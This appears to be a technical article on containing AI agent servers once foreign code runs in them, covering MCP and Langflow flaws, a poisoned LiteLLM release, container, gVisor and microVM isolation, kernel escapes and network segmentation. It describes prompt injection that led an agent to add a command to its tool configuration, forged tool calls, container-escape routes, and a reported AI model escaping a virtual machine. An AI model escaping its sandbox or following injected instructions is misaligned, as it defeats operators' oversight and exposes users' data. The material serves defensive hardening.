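# Containing an agent server after code execution: container isolation, network segmentation and least-privilege secrets

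## What an agent server is and how foreign code comes to run in it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools in a loop. The model receives the task, outputs a tool call (such as a web search, database query or shell command), receives the result, and repeats until it judges the task complete. An agent server is a long-running service that runs agents for many users at once. It receives the users' requests and calls models and tools for the agents. It typically holds keys to paid model services, reads and writes the database of past conversations, and can act on the mailboxes, code repositories or cloud machines that its agents manage.

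Code execution is the ability to run commands or programs of one's choice inside a process, whether through a flaw or a feature. On most servers it is a serious security failure that an attacker has to cause. On an agent server it may be part of normal operation, since many agents write and run programs. Operators therefore have to ask what foreign code could reach once it runs, as well as how to keep it out. What it could reach depends first on the server's layout.

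### The parts and what they need from each other

LangChain, a company best known for its open-source libraries for building agents, makes Agent Server, whose design is fairly typical. According to LangChain's *Agent Server*, API servers handle clients and queue workers run the agents. Both share PostgreSQL, a relational database, and Redis, an in-memory store used here mainly for signalling.

When a client requests a run, the API server puts a marker into a Redis list. The marker wakes a worker but contains nothing about the run, so the worker fetches the details from PostgreSQL. It then starts the agent, calls the model provider, carries out the tool calls and writes checkpoints. A checkpoint is the saved state of an agent's run, from which a worker can resume it. An intruder who can alter a checkpoint may be able to use it to execute code. The agent's output goes into a Redis channel,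 and the API server forwards it to the client. Cancellation requests travel in the opposite direction.

LangChain's *LangSmith data plane* describes what each store holds. PostgreSQL holds threads (conversations), runs, scheduled jobs, long-term memory and, by default, checkpoints, which operators can move to MongoDB. Redis stores no user or run data, only signals and a counter that limits a run to three attempts, but agents' output passes through it on the way to the client. A separate secrets store manages the keys and passwords. In the simplest set-up, described in LangChain's *Deploy Standalone Server*, the operator gives the server its database address, its Redis address and an API key as environment variables, which are named values that any code in the process can read.

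| Part | Connections it opens | What it must hold |
|---|---|---|
| API server | PostgreSQL, Redis | Address and password of each |
| Queue worker | PostgreSQL, Redis, model providers, tools, tracing service | The same, plus model keys, tool credentials and a tracing key |
| Listener, where the vendor's control plane manages deployments | The control plane | An API key, and permission to create, change and delete deployments |
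| PostgreSQL and Redis | None for the agent's run | Nothing belonging to the other parts |

The queue worker is the part that would expose the most if compromised. It also needs internet access, at least to reach the model provider. LangChain's servers also send traces (records of each step an agent takes) to the company's own service, unless a self-hosting operator turns this off or keeps the traces in-house. LangChain warns that a prolonged loss of either PostgreSQL or Redis makes the whole server unavailable, so an operator cannot simply cut the worker off from these stores when something looks wrong. Containment has to leave the worker's connections open and limit what code can do over them.

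### What an intruder inherits

The kernel, the core of an operating system, attaches permissions to each process: a user account, a set of open files and network connections, and a region of memory. When code in the process tries to open a file, the kernel checks the identity of the process, regardless of whether the developers or an attacker wrote the code. An attacker who can run code in a process therefore has all of that process's permissions.

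Foreign code running in a queue worker can read the database password from the environment, and it can probably use a connection that is already open and authenticated. The server's own rules offer little protection. If the developers wrote a function that lets each user read only that user's threads, foreign code can skip the function and query the database directly. A privilege boundary does help, because it is enforced outside the process and limits what code inside the process can access.

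The reach of a compromised process is the set of resources that code in it can use, either directly or through what it finds. For example, if a configuration file contains a cloud key that the agents never use, everything the key opens is still within reach. Lateral movement is going from one compromised machine or service to another, usually with a credential found this way.

The classic remedy is the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It holds that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They proposed it chiefly to limit the damage from an accident or error, and compared it to the military's "need-to-know" rule. It works equally well against an intruder, who can't use a program to gain permissions the program never had.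 The principle is hard to apply to a queue worker because its job seems to require nearly every privilege at once.

### Features that run code by design

Some products offer code execution openly. The self-hosted version of LangSmith, LangChain's monitoring product, includes a service that LangChain lists as the "Arbitrary Code Execution" backend. The features that surprise operators are the ones that can run code but are described as doing something else.

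The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard through which agents use tools. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic created it in late 2024 and gave it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through the protocol. In the protocol's STDIO mode, the agent's software starts the MCP server as a child process on its own machine and communicates with it through standard input and output. The software takes the command that starts this process from configuration, so anyone who can write the configuration can run a program.

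The web interface of Letta, a hosted platform for agents with memory, let logged-in users register MCP servers over network connections only, but the server behind the interface also accepted the STDIO type. *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that researchers at the security company OX Security used this to run commands on Letta's production machines. They found the same setting open without a login in Langflow, a popular visual tool for building agents, and counted more than 915 Langflow instances exposed to the internet.

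OX Security calls this a systemic flaw in MCP itself. It argues that the official libraries execute whatever command they receive, even if the command doesn't start an MCP server, and that every product built on them inherits the risk. It reports more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, and lists ten affected products. Anthropic declined to change the design. It called the behaviour expected and the STDIO model a secure default, and left developers to check inputs. It also told the researchers, in a statement printed by ITPro, that there was no valid vulnerability because the user has to approve the file change.

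That last defence fits a desktop code editor, where somebody sits at the screen, but does little for Letta, where the attacker submits the configuration. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* gives a better one: running an MCP server already lets it execute code, so the library that launches it cannot protect anyone from it, and a deployment that needs isolation must enforce it itself. This seems right as far as it goes, because the library's launch function exists to start programs.

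OX's figures also need careful reading, because they count downloads of a library, and a copy is dangerous only where an outsider can influence the launch command. Cantina, another security firm, identifies that influence as the problem. Still, the default deserves some of the blame, because the developers of ten separate products made much the same mistake. The flyingpenguin blog post *Ox Security Report* lists the four changes that OX proposed: launching only from fixed manifests, blocking high-risk commands by default, requiring an explicit "dangerous mode" setting, and verifying the publishers in MCP marketplaces. OX's own evidence counts against blocking commands. Flowise, another agent builder, already permitted only certain commands and stripped special characters, but the researchers got around this in one step because a permitted program could start others. Requiring the "dangerous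 mode" setting would at least make the danger visible to developers, who would need to add only a line of code.

The two sides give operators nearly the same advice, and neither expects the launch mechanism to provide containment. OX recommends running MCP-enabled services in a sandbox, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends launching local servers with minimal privileges and restricted access to files and the network.

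### A flaw in the server

The clearest recent example of an ordinary vulnerability also comes from Langflow. Langflow lets users publish an agent workflow, or "flow", so that strangers can build and run it without logging in. Because of a flaw, CVE-2026-33017, the part of the server that handled these requests also accepted a flow definition from the caller. Flow definitions can contain Python code, which Langflow ran without a sandbox. An attacker needed only network access to the server.

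Langflow's maintainers published their advisory on March 17, 2026, at 20:05 UTC. The security company Sysdig had put decoy Langflow servers on several cloud networks, and it recorded the first attack at 16:04 the next day, about 20 hours later. No public exploit code existed yet. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) concludes that attackers worked directly from the advisory's text.

The attacks came from six addresses over 48 hours. The first four sources, which Sysdig suspects were a single operator, only tested whether the flaw worked. Another attacker then looked through directories and checked which account the code was running under. It was Langflow's own account, as expected, since foreign code inherits the server's authority. About 25 hours after the advisory, an attacker copied out the environment variables and searched for database and configuration files. On a working Langflow server,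 these variables and files would normally include database connection strings, model keys and cloud credentials.

Since these were decoys, the record shows what attackers try and how soon, but not how many real operators lost anything. The timing is still worrying, because Sysdig puts the median time for an organisation to deploy a patch at roughly 20 days. If that is close, many servers will be attacked before they are patched, and the damage will depend on what the process could access.

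### Text that becomes code

An attacker may be able to run code through prompt injection, without a software flaw in the usual sense. Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that makes the agent follow an outsider's instructions. The text can be in a web page, an email or a tool's output. If the agent has a tool that runs code, or if another program executes the agent's output, the injected text can cause the attacker's code to run.

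Filtering out such text is hard because agents need some instructions from outside. A tool's description, for example, has to change what the agent does, or the agent couldn't learn to use the tool. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares this to programs that load new code while running, as a browser does with every page. Browsers manage this by tracking which site a script came from and confining it accordingly. Agents mostly lack both protections, because the origin of an instruction is hard to establish and the so-called sandbox often relies on the model's own judgement.

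The best server-side case is again in Langflow, whose assistant writes new components on request and then validates them. According to the GCVE advisory *Langflow has Authenticated Code Execution in Agentic Assistant Validation* (2026), validation ran the model's code inside the main server process. An attacker needed access to the assistant and some influence over what the model wrote. Version 1.9.0 fixes the flaw. This is a reported flaw, not a recorded attack. The simplest attacker is a user of the assistant, so no third party has to hide text in a document.

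OX Security demonstrated the fuller chain, but on a desktop, in Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent. Hostile text from a website led the agent to add an entry to its MCP configuration, and the editor then ran the command in that entry. The user never saw what the change contained, which also weakens Anthropic's argument from user approval. This route therefore has less direct evidence for agent servers than the others do, though every step in the chain exists.

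One of those links is that tools trust what a model sends them. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker who knows the format of a tool call can get a model to repeat text in that format, and the agent framework then treats the repeated text as a real call. The paper reproduced this on six frameworks, including LangChain's LangGraph. A tool should therefore treat every argument from a model as potentially hostile.

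They then tested whether tools do. Their system read each tool's description to work out what its inputs ought to be, bombarded it with inputs that broke those expectations for 60 seconds, and flagged cases where the tool went along. After discarding 103 false alarms and merging 152 duplicates by hand, they had 253 flaws in 118 of 273 MCP servers. The headline is alarming and the breakdown less so:

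- 115 flaws let hostile text through into the tool's output.
- 64 let a caller access files outside the intended folder.
- 58 let a caller forge log entries.
- 7 let a caller direct the server's own network requests.
- 5 leaked data, and 1 left a temporary file behind.
- 3 allowed operating system commands.

So only about one in a hundred gives code execution outright. The 64 file flaws may matter more than their name suggests, since a file outside the intended folder can easily contain a password. The sample is also biased, because Ananto and colleagues could test only servers that ran without outside credentials or databases, and had to drop many others. A flaw in those dropped servers would give an intruder the most.

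### A poisoned dependency

Foreign code can also arrive with a software update. LiteLLM is a Python library that gives programs a single interface to many model providers, and many agent frameworks install it automatically. On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two altered versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, then encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain whose name resembled LiteLLM's. An agent server typically holds much the same kinds of data.

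The code also tried to spread to other machines without a human directing it, a form of automated lateral movement. FutureSearch (2026), which first reported the release to PyPI, found that it spread to Kubernetes clusters, the groups of machines on which many organisations run their containers. LiteLLM seems to have been one step in a longer campaign. Its maintainers believe that the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that ran in LiteLLM's build process. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy on March 19 through several other projects to LiteLLM and, three days later, to the Telnyx package.

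LiteLLM says the releases were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. The longer figure is more plausible, because PyPI estimates normal traffic at about 1,700 installs a minute, which would yield only about 68,000 installs of all versions in 40 minutes. From the same numbers, PyPI infers that 40 to 50 percent of installs fetched the newest version. The official LiteLLM Docker image was unaffected because its builders had pinned the exact version of each dependency. The download count does not show how many servers had secrets stolen, since automated test systems account for many installs and some of those systems hold little worth stealing.

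In this case, the code arrived as part of the agent server's program and had the program's full authority. Nobody had to attack the server, so there was no hostile request to block or suspicious prompt to detect. The only remaining obstacles were whatever limits the operator had set on the process from outside.

### Least privilege when nobody knows the task in advance

Saltzer and Schroeder's rule assumes that somebody can say what a program's job requires. For an ordinary application, this is tedious but possible. The developer of a phone app knows what the app does and requests matching permissions, and an outside analyst can read the code to check whether the app needs them. An agent has no such code to read, because its job comes from a request the user has just typed and may change with the next one.

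Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, that the work is finished. Under least privilege, the agent could open that issue and write in its comment box, but could do nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. Nobody could have written this policy before the request arrived. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent no longer needs to write anything, so its permissions should change, but it has already read the issue page, which may contain an outsider's instructions. Any system that works out the new permissions from the whole conversation would base them partly on any such instructions. Wiping the agent's memory before each new request would be safe, but the agent would lose the context of its earlier work.

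They suggest policy languages that a computer can reason about formally, so that adding a permission has predictable consequences, but they present this as a research problem rather than a finished tool. They are also sceptical of letting a model decide which requests to allow. A model that correctly refuses 99 percent of forbidden requests gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying until one gets through.

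This difficulty affects only part of the server. A queue worker needs PostgreSQL, Redis and a model provider whatever the user typed, so an operator can write those permissions down once and have something outside the process enforce them. The tools, however, vary with the task, so a fixed policy for them will be too generous for most requests or too strict for a few. Operators who get complaints about a strict policy will tend to choose a generous one.

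## Containers, sandboxed kernels and small virtual machines

An agent server usually runs in a container, so most operators already have one privilege boundary around it. A container is a set of ordinary Linux processes to which the kernel shows only part of the machine. The processes see their own files, process list and network address, as if they were on a separate computer, but they share a kernel with the host (the machine that runs the container) and with every other container on it. An attacker who gets from inside a container to the host, which is called a container escape, can usually read the files and secrets of every other workload on the machine.

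### How Linux puts a container together

Docker and Kubernetes use a smaller program called a runtime to create containers. The default runtime is runc, according to *runc container breakout vulnerabilities a technical overview* (2025) from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes. runc sets up the kernel's restrictions and then starts the operator's program inside them.

Namespaces control what a process can see. A mount namespace gives the container its own file tree, a process namespace hides the host's other processes, and a network namespace provides separate interfaces and addresses. A user namespace, which many set-ups leave out, maps user IDs so that root inside the container is an account with no special rights outside it.

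Control groups limit the container's use of resources such as memory, processor time and the number of processes. They keep a runaway agent from using up what other workloads on the host need, but they don't limit what it can see. Linux divides root's authority into separate powers called capabilities, such as changing network settings or loading code into the kernel. A container normally starts with a small set of them, so its root user is weaker than the host's.

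The last standard layer filters system calls, which are a program's requests to the kernel, such as to open a file or start a process. With seccomp, the kernel compares the number and simple arguments of each call with a list before acting on it. Docker's default list is loose. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) cites an older count of 44 blocked calls out of more than 300 and finds that the current version lets 361 calls through unconditionally. Many hosts also run AppArmor or SELinux, security modules that check the operation the kernel is about to perform, whichever call led to it.

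The same kernel enforces all of these restrictions. If the permitted calls can reach a flaw in that kernel, an intruder in any container can try to use it to attack the whole host.

### Settings that undo it

An operator can remove most of this protection with one line of configuration that runs the container in privileged mode. This mode gives the container every capability and access to the host's devices, and turns off its filters. Sometimes the software enables it without the operator choosing it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found it hard-coded in Daytona, an open-source platform for running agents' code, where it turned off Docker's seccomp filter and AppArmor profile. The operator could restore them only by patching Daytona.

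Running a container as root without a user namespace is a less obvious mistake. The container's root then has the same user ID as the host's root, and only the remaining restrictions limit what it can do. Sarai (2025) explains in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* that Linux protects many of the kernel's control files with ordinary file permissions, so a real root account can write to them as soon as another guard fails. The developers of LXC, another container system, consider any container without a user namespace fundamentally insecure and do not count an escape from one as a security flaw.

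Host networking removes the container's separate network namespace, so code in the container can connect to services that listen only on the host's internal address. Administrators often leave these services without a password because outsiders can't reach them. A host mount makes a host directory available inside the container. If that directory holds system files and the container can write to it, an intruder can take over the host without exploiting a software flaw.

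The most tempting host mount for an agent server is the Docker socket, a file through which programs send commands to the Docker daemon. The daemon is the background service that creates containers, and it normally runs as root. Developers mount the socket so that the server can start a fresh container for each piece of generated code. But the daemon carries out any command it receives, including one to create a privileged container with access to the host's entire disk. Code execution in the server therefore amounts to root on the host. Even if the generated code is well confined, the server that launches it is hardly confined at all, which is one reason to have a separate code runner do the launching.

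### What Kubernetes forbids at each level

Kubernetes runs containers in pods, groups of one or more containers that share a network address. Its *Pod Security Standards* define three levels of permission for pods.

The Privileged level restricts nothing and is meant for infrastructure software that trusted administrators manage. Baseline blocks the known ways to reach the host. It bans privileged mode, the host's namespaces and every mount of a host directory, which would also block mounting the Docker socket. It lets a container add capabilities only from a list of 13, and it stops a pod from explicitly switching off seccomp. But a Baseline pod can still run as root or omit the seccomp setting.

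Restricted, the strictest level, adds five requirements to Baseline:

- The container must run as a user other than root.
- It must drop all capabilities and may take back only the one for listening on low-numbered ports.
- Its processes may not gain privileges later, for example through a program that runs as root whoever starts it.
- It must have a seccomp profile, either the runtime's default or one the operator supplies.
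- It may use only eight types of storage volume.

A queue worker's routine work needs nothing on the forbidden list. But agents that install system packages usually need root, which is a good reason to run their commands somewhere else.

Kubernetes enforces the standards when somebody asks it to create a pod. An admission controller compares the requested settings with the policy and admits or denies the request (Kubernetes, 2021). The check covers the pod's configuration, not what the program does later. Even a Restricted pod shares the host's kernel. The standards don't require a sandboxed runtime, because Kubernetes has no agreed definition of one. According to the standards, a workload with its own kernel can more safely have extra privileges, so an agent that needs root might have it inside a virtual machine.

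### One system call, three routes

When a script written by an agent opens a file in an ordinary container, the system call goes straight to the host kernel. The kernel runs the seccomp filter, looks up the file in the container's mount namespace, checks permissions and returns a handle. To take over the host, an attacker has to find one usable flaw in runc or in the kernel code behind the permitted calls.

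gVisor, which Google developed, puts another program in between. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describes its two parts. The Sentry is a process that reimplements much of the Linux kernel as an ordinary program. It catches the script's call, using either seccomp or the processor's virtualization features, and handles it itself. If the file is on the host, the Sentry turns to the Gofer, a separate process that does the file access. The script never makes a call to the host kernel directly. The attacker has to break the Sentry or the Gofer first, and then needs a flaw in the host kernel that the broken process can still reach. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the Sentry's own seccomp filter allowed it 84 calls.

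A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, built to start fast and run one workload. The guest's Linux kernel handles the script's system calls. To read from disk, the guest kernel sends a request to a virtual disk, and a program on the host called the virtual machine monitor carries out the read. KVM, a component of the host's kernel, uses the processor to keep the guest's memory apart from everything else. To escape, an attacker usually has to take control of the guest's kernel first, because ordinary programs can't operate the virtual devices freely, and then exploit a flaw in the monitor's device code or in KVM. An attacker who gets in through the monitor is still limited by the restrictions placed on it, such as Firecracker's filter, which allows only 55 system calls.

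Firecracker is Amazon's virtual machine monitor. Before it, most such projects used QEMU, a general-purpose monitor with more than 1.4 million lines of code, according to the Firecracker paper. LWN, a Linux news site, reports that Firecracker has about 50,000 lines, written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Much of the reduction comes from leaving out devices. According to AWS, a guest gets a network card, a disk and a one-button keyboard used to reset the machine.

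Kata Containers is a runtime that replaces runc. The operator still describes an ordinary container, but Kata runs it in a virtual machine, using QEMU, Firecracker or another monitor. Kata can also share the host's files with the guest through an additional program on the host, which an attacker can try to exploit too.

| Boundary | What answers the script's call | What an attacker must break to reach the host | Different host calls observed |
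|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container (runc) | The host's kernel | The host's kernel, or the runtime | 62 |
| gVisor | The Sentry | The Sentry or Gofer, then the host's kernel through fewer calls | 41 |
| Firecracker | The guest's kernel | Usually the guest's kernel, then Firecracker's devices or KVM | 13 |

The last column comes from Andronchik and Lokhmakov, who loaded two common Python data libraries 100 times in each system and recorded which calls reached the host. A smaller number means less exposed code, but it doesn't measure how many flaws that code contains.

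They also tried 14 functions that past kernel attacks had used. gVisor left 5 reachable, Firecracker 7 and the ordinary container 11, while two other microVM products left 11 and 12. Those totals are hard to compare, because a call inside a virtual machine reaches the guest's kernel first, where a flaw is much less useful to an attacker. Arrakis, the product with 12, does look bad for giving ordinary programs in the guest a working connection to KVM, which exposes a complicated interface for no obvious benefit. The label "microVM" is clearly not enough to judge a product's isolation.

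### What the stronger boundaries cost

Published start-up times for Firecracker differ by more than a factor of ten, mostly because they measure different things. LWN gives about 12 milliseconds to start the monitor and another 125 until the guest's first program runs. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) timed the full start of a container and got 2.4 seconds for Firecracker, 1.9 for Kata, 0.68 for gVisor and 0.57 for Docker. That paper promotes a competing product, Edera, but it explains why its Firecracker figure is higher than usual. The longer times are closer to the delay a user would notice while waiting for a sandbox.

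The Firecracker paper reports a memory overhead of less than 5 megabytes per container, but this excludes the memory that the operator assigns to the guest.

Throughput looks worse. *Nanvix* (2026), which presents another new design, replayed a record of requests to a serverless platform, where short programs start on demand. One machine sustained 4,310 requests a second with plain processes, 43.1 with Firecracker and 8.62 with gVisor. The test is coarse, since the nine systems produced only four different values, and it penalises slow starts heavily. The results are relevant to an operator who starts a new sandbox for every snippet of code, but much less so to one running a queue worker that starts once and runs for weeks.

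*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes healthcare agents running under gVisor, is a better guide for a long-running worker. gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection, while a model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to reply. Sequential file reads were 20 to 40 percent slower, but the agents spent little time waiting for files. That slowdown would matter more for an agent that compiles large programs all day.

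In the memory tests of *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025), ordinary containers and gVisor slowed down as workloads on the same machine competed for locks in the host's kernel. Firecracker was slow at first, while it was acquiring memory, but its speed then held steady. *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026) tested web servers and found that Kata had the lowest throughput of the systems compared at almost every file size.

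The delay seems acceptable for the agent server itself, given how slow models are. Compatibility may be the bigger obstacle. *Sandlock* (2026), which proposes a lighter tool, notes that gVisor can cause problems for build software that depends on fine details of system calls.

### Escapes that need a chosen image

The container escapes of 2025 and 2026 differ most in what the attacker must already control. In November 2025 Sarai announced three flaws in runc, all of them races or missing checks during start-up. They let a hostile container write to the kernel's control files and then take over the host. The attacker had to influence how a container started, and could do this through custom mounts, an untrusted image (the packaged file system from which a container starts) or the build instructions for an image.

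An agent server meets that condition if it builds images from users' files or has access to the Docker socket, but an intruder who merely runs code in a finished container does not. The flaws are fixed in runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3. User namespaces or a non-root account would have blocked two of them, and rootless containers, in which runc itself runs without full privileges, would have blocked most of the third. AppArmor and SELinux were little help because the third flaw could bypass them. Sarai also warned that two other runtimes, crun and youki, had similar flaws, so switching runtimes would not have been an easy fix.

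NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processors, had a flaw with a similar precondition. A privileged program that ran during start-up accepted settings from the container's image, so a hostile image could run its own code on the host. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 9.0 out of 10. TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* reports the security firm Wiz's estimate that it affected 37 percent of cloud environments. Agent servers that run models on their own hardware often need the toolkit, while those that call a model over the internet don't.

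### Escapes that need only running code

Kernel flaws are more serious for an agent server, because exploiting them may require only the ability to run code, which the server offers its users. The worst recent case is Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), which researchers disclosed on April 29, 2026, and which affects Linux kernels going back to 2017. The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) notes that AI-assisted analysis helped to find it.

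The Copy Fail flaw lets an ordinary program alter the Linux kernel's in-memory copies of files that the program is only supposed to read. Linux keeps these copies in the page cache, which namespaces do not divide between containers. Im (2026) explains in *Copy Fail* that containers built on the same base image can therefore read the same altered copy. Im's team also used the flaw to get from an unprivileged container to root on a machine in Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. Tools that scan images or disks miss the alteration because the file on disk never changes.

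Docker's default settings allowed the type of socket that the attack needs. Docker (2026) describes two updates that addressed this. The first blocked that socket with seccomp, but Linux has an older call that creates sockets from arguments stored in the program's memory, where seccomp can't inspect them. Docker blocked the older call entirely, which broke networking for many 32-bit programs. The second update, version 29.4.3, restored the call and used AppArmor and SELinux to block the dangerous socket when the kernel creates it. Hosts without either module remained exposed through the older call until they had a patched kernel. Ubuntu still had no patch on May 27, when Docker wrote its account, four weeks after the disclosure.

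Two companies that rent out sandboxes for agents assessed their own exposure to the flaw. Daytona (2026), whose sandboxes share the host's kernel, found that customers' code could reach the flaw and could have affected files that other customers on the same machine were reading. It saw no escape to the host. Srnka (2026) reports in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why* that E2B, which uses Firecracker, was not exposed. Although these are self-assessments, they match what the two architectures would predict, and Im lists gVisor, Kata and microVMs among the measures that stop the attack.

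Im includes gVisor on the grounds that it shares no page cache with the host, which is probably too simple. According to *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage*, gVisor does not necessarily make private copies of files stored on the host, and information can leak through the shared cache. gVisor still blocks this attack's route into the kernel, but an attacker may learn something by observing the cache.

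Other kernel flaws in 2026 had equally modest preconditions. Aviatrix describes CVE-2026-23111, a memory error in the kernel's packet filter that lets an unprivileged user become root and escape a container. Eventus Security's *Linux Kernel Vulnerability Grants Local Root Access* covers what appears to be the same flaw and reports that the attacker must be able to create user namespaces. This complicates the advice about runc. An operator makes a container safer by putting it in a user namespace, but letting code inside the container create more user namespaces exposes additional kernel code.

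Attackers can also use old flaws. CSA Singapore's *High-Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* (2026), a government alert from June, warns that attackers were escaping containers through a weakness in control groups that Linux developers had fixed in 2022. In October, Gayathri G's *CVE-2026-64531* (2026) described a 13-year-old flaw in the kernel's virtual networking code that lets a local user gain root access. An exploit was already public.

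### Escapes from virtual machines and gVisor

A separate kernel would have contained most of these attacks, but the software around that kernel has flaws too. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a Firecracker flaw that Anthropic reported. Kata has at least four, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-47243* (2026), GCVE (2026), Averlon's *CVE-2026-50540* and GitLab's *CVE-2026-24834* (2026).

| Flaw | What the attacker needs first | What it can give |
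|---|---|---|
| Firecracker, CVE-2026-5747 | Root in the guest, an optional device mode, and for code execution a further condition such as a custom guest kernel | A crash, or possibly code execution on the host |
| Kata, CVE-2026-47243 | Root in the guest, in a configuration where the host's file-sharing program runs as root without confinement | Root on the host |
| Kata, CVE-2026-44210 | The ability to set annotations (extra settings) on a pod | An escape from the virtual machine |
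| Kata, CVE-2026-50540 | The same, plus a way to place a file where the host can read it | Root on the host |
| Kata, CVE-2026-24834 | Code in the container, with the Cloud Hypervisor monitor | Root in the guest, apparently no further in most set-ups |

None of the five flaws broke the processor's separation of memory. The Firecracker flaw was in an emulated device, and the worst Kata flaws were in file sharing and in the settings Kata accepted. CVE-2026-44210 required only influence over a pod's settings, which an agent server may well have if it creates pods for its agents. CVE-2026-50540 required that influence and a way to place a file where the host could read it. The last flaw may be more serious than it looks because another flaw in the table requires root in the guest, though the two may not apply to the same configuration.

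gVisor's flaw from this period, in OSV's *CVE-2025-2713* (2025), was a mistake with file permissions. Its runtime started with root-like rights, and an unprivileged local user could read restricted files.

Fixes can also reach products late. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that coordinated fixes usually appeared in the underlying engines on the day of disclosure, but products took anywhere from no time to more than 471 days to adopt new versions. E2B's self-hosted software had kept the same default Firecracker version, 1.14.1, for 399 days. CVE-2026-5747 affects that version, but only if the operator has enabled the optional device mode. People who choose a microVM for its small attack surface should probably also ask about its update schedule.

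Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that an AI model built for security work escaped an ordinary QEMU virtual machine three times, eventually using previously unknown flaws.

### Kubernetes Agent Sandbox

Setting all this up by hand for thousands of short-lived environments would be tedious. Agent Sandbox, an open-source Kubernetes project that Google announced in November 2025, is an attempt to standardise it. The operator describes an environment as a Sandbox, a new Kubernetes resource type that contains an ordinary pod description, and the project's controller creates and manages the pod. A developer can request a sandbox, run a command in it and shut it down with a few lines of Python or Go.

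Agent Sandbox manages the sandboxes and relies on other software to isolate them. Agent Sandbox's *gVisor Isolation* shows the operator adding a single field, `runtimeClassName`, to the pod description and setting it to `gvisor`. Agent Sandbox's *Kata Containers Isolation* sets the same field to `kata-qemu` to run the pod in a virtual machine. gVisor is easier to deploy than Kata in a cloud, where the host is often already a virtual machine. On such a host, Kata would have to run one virtual machine inside another, which not every provider's machines support.

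An operator could easily miss the importance of that field. *Introducing Agent Sandbox* (Royal, 2025) describes the project as built on gVisor, but the documentation describes gVisor as something the operator adds. A Sandbox without the field would run under the cluster's usual runtime, which on most clusters would make it an ordinary container despite its name.

To hide slow starts, administrators can keep a warm pool of sandboxes that are already running when agents request them. Royal says that this brings the delay below a second, up to 90 percent better than a cold start, though the figure comes from the vendor. The pool only moves the work of starting a sandbox to an earlier time, and the operator pays for machines while they sit idle. Google's Kubernetes service can also save a running pod as a snapshot and restore it later, which reduces spending on idle machines.

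### What still gets through

All of these boundaries protect the host's kernel, but an intruder in an agent server may not be interested in it. A microVM would not have stopped attackers from copying environment variables from the decoy Langflow servers, because they didn't need to escape a container to read variables that belonged to the process they had already entered.

*Tide* (2026) describes the usual layout of hosted agent platforms, in which each agent gets its own microVM. The microVM contains the agent's files, the tool processes and the harness, which is the program that calls the model and carries out its tool calls. This protects customers from one another very well, but foreign code in the microVM runs beside the harness and may be able to read any model key or mailbox token the harness holds.

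The kernel's restrictions also don't control where a permitted connection goes. gVisor carries the container's network traffic, so a database that accepts connections from the container will accept them from an intruder in it. *Caging the Agents* credits gVisor with stopping an agent from moving on to neighbouring infrastructure, but this is true only of the host's files and processes. Blocking the database connections takes a network policy, and even that may be too coarse for some tools. *Sandlock* points out that containers, gVisor and microVMs cannot by themselves allow reads from a web service while blocking changes to it.

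The strictest Kubernetes standard, Restricted, has the same limit. It allows pods to use eight types of volume, including `secret`, which delivers passwords and keys to the program inside. A pod can meet every requirement of the standard, run under gVisor or Kata, and still hold a database password that lets whoever controls the process delete every conversation the server has stored.

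## Limiting which addresses the server can reach

An intruder who can't get out of the container can still open network connections from it. Rules enforced outside the process, usually by the host's kernel or another machine on the network, determine which addresses those connections can reach. The common tools for deploying an agent server set almost no such rules by default.

### What Docker Compose and Kubernetes allow by default

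Docker Compose starts a group of containers from one configuration file. According to Docker's *Networking in Compose*, Compose connects them all to a single network, where each container can find the others by name. If the file lists an agent server, PostgreSQL, Redis and an internal dashboard, code in the agent server can connect to the other three. It can also connect to the internet, because Compose networks have outside access unless the operator turns it off.

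Leaving the database's port unpublished doesn't change this. Publishing a port makes it available on the host's address to programs outside the network. Containers on the same network connect to the database directly, so leaving the port unpublished blocks outside programs but doesn't stop an intruder who is already in the agent server.

The operator can instead define several networks and choose which containers join each one. Containers with no network in common can't connect to each other. Marking a network as `internal` also removes its route to the outside, which suits PostgreSQL and Redis. But a queue worker that also joins an ordinary network to call its model provider can still reach the whole internet.

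A better layout connects the worker only to internal networks and puts a proxy with outside access on one of them. One of Docker's examples uses a proxy container as the outbound gateway but leaves the application's own network with its default internet access, so the application could bypass the proxy.

Kubernetes is just as open, and usually lets an intruder reach more systems. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* explains that a pod can accept and open any connection until a policy selects it. Many companies run several teams' software on one cluster, so an intruder in one team's queue worker may be able to connect to another team's database.

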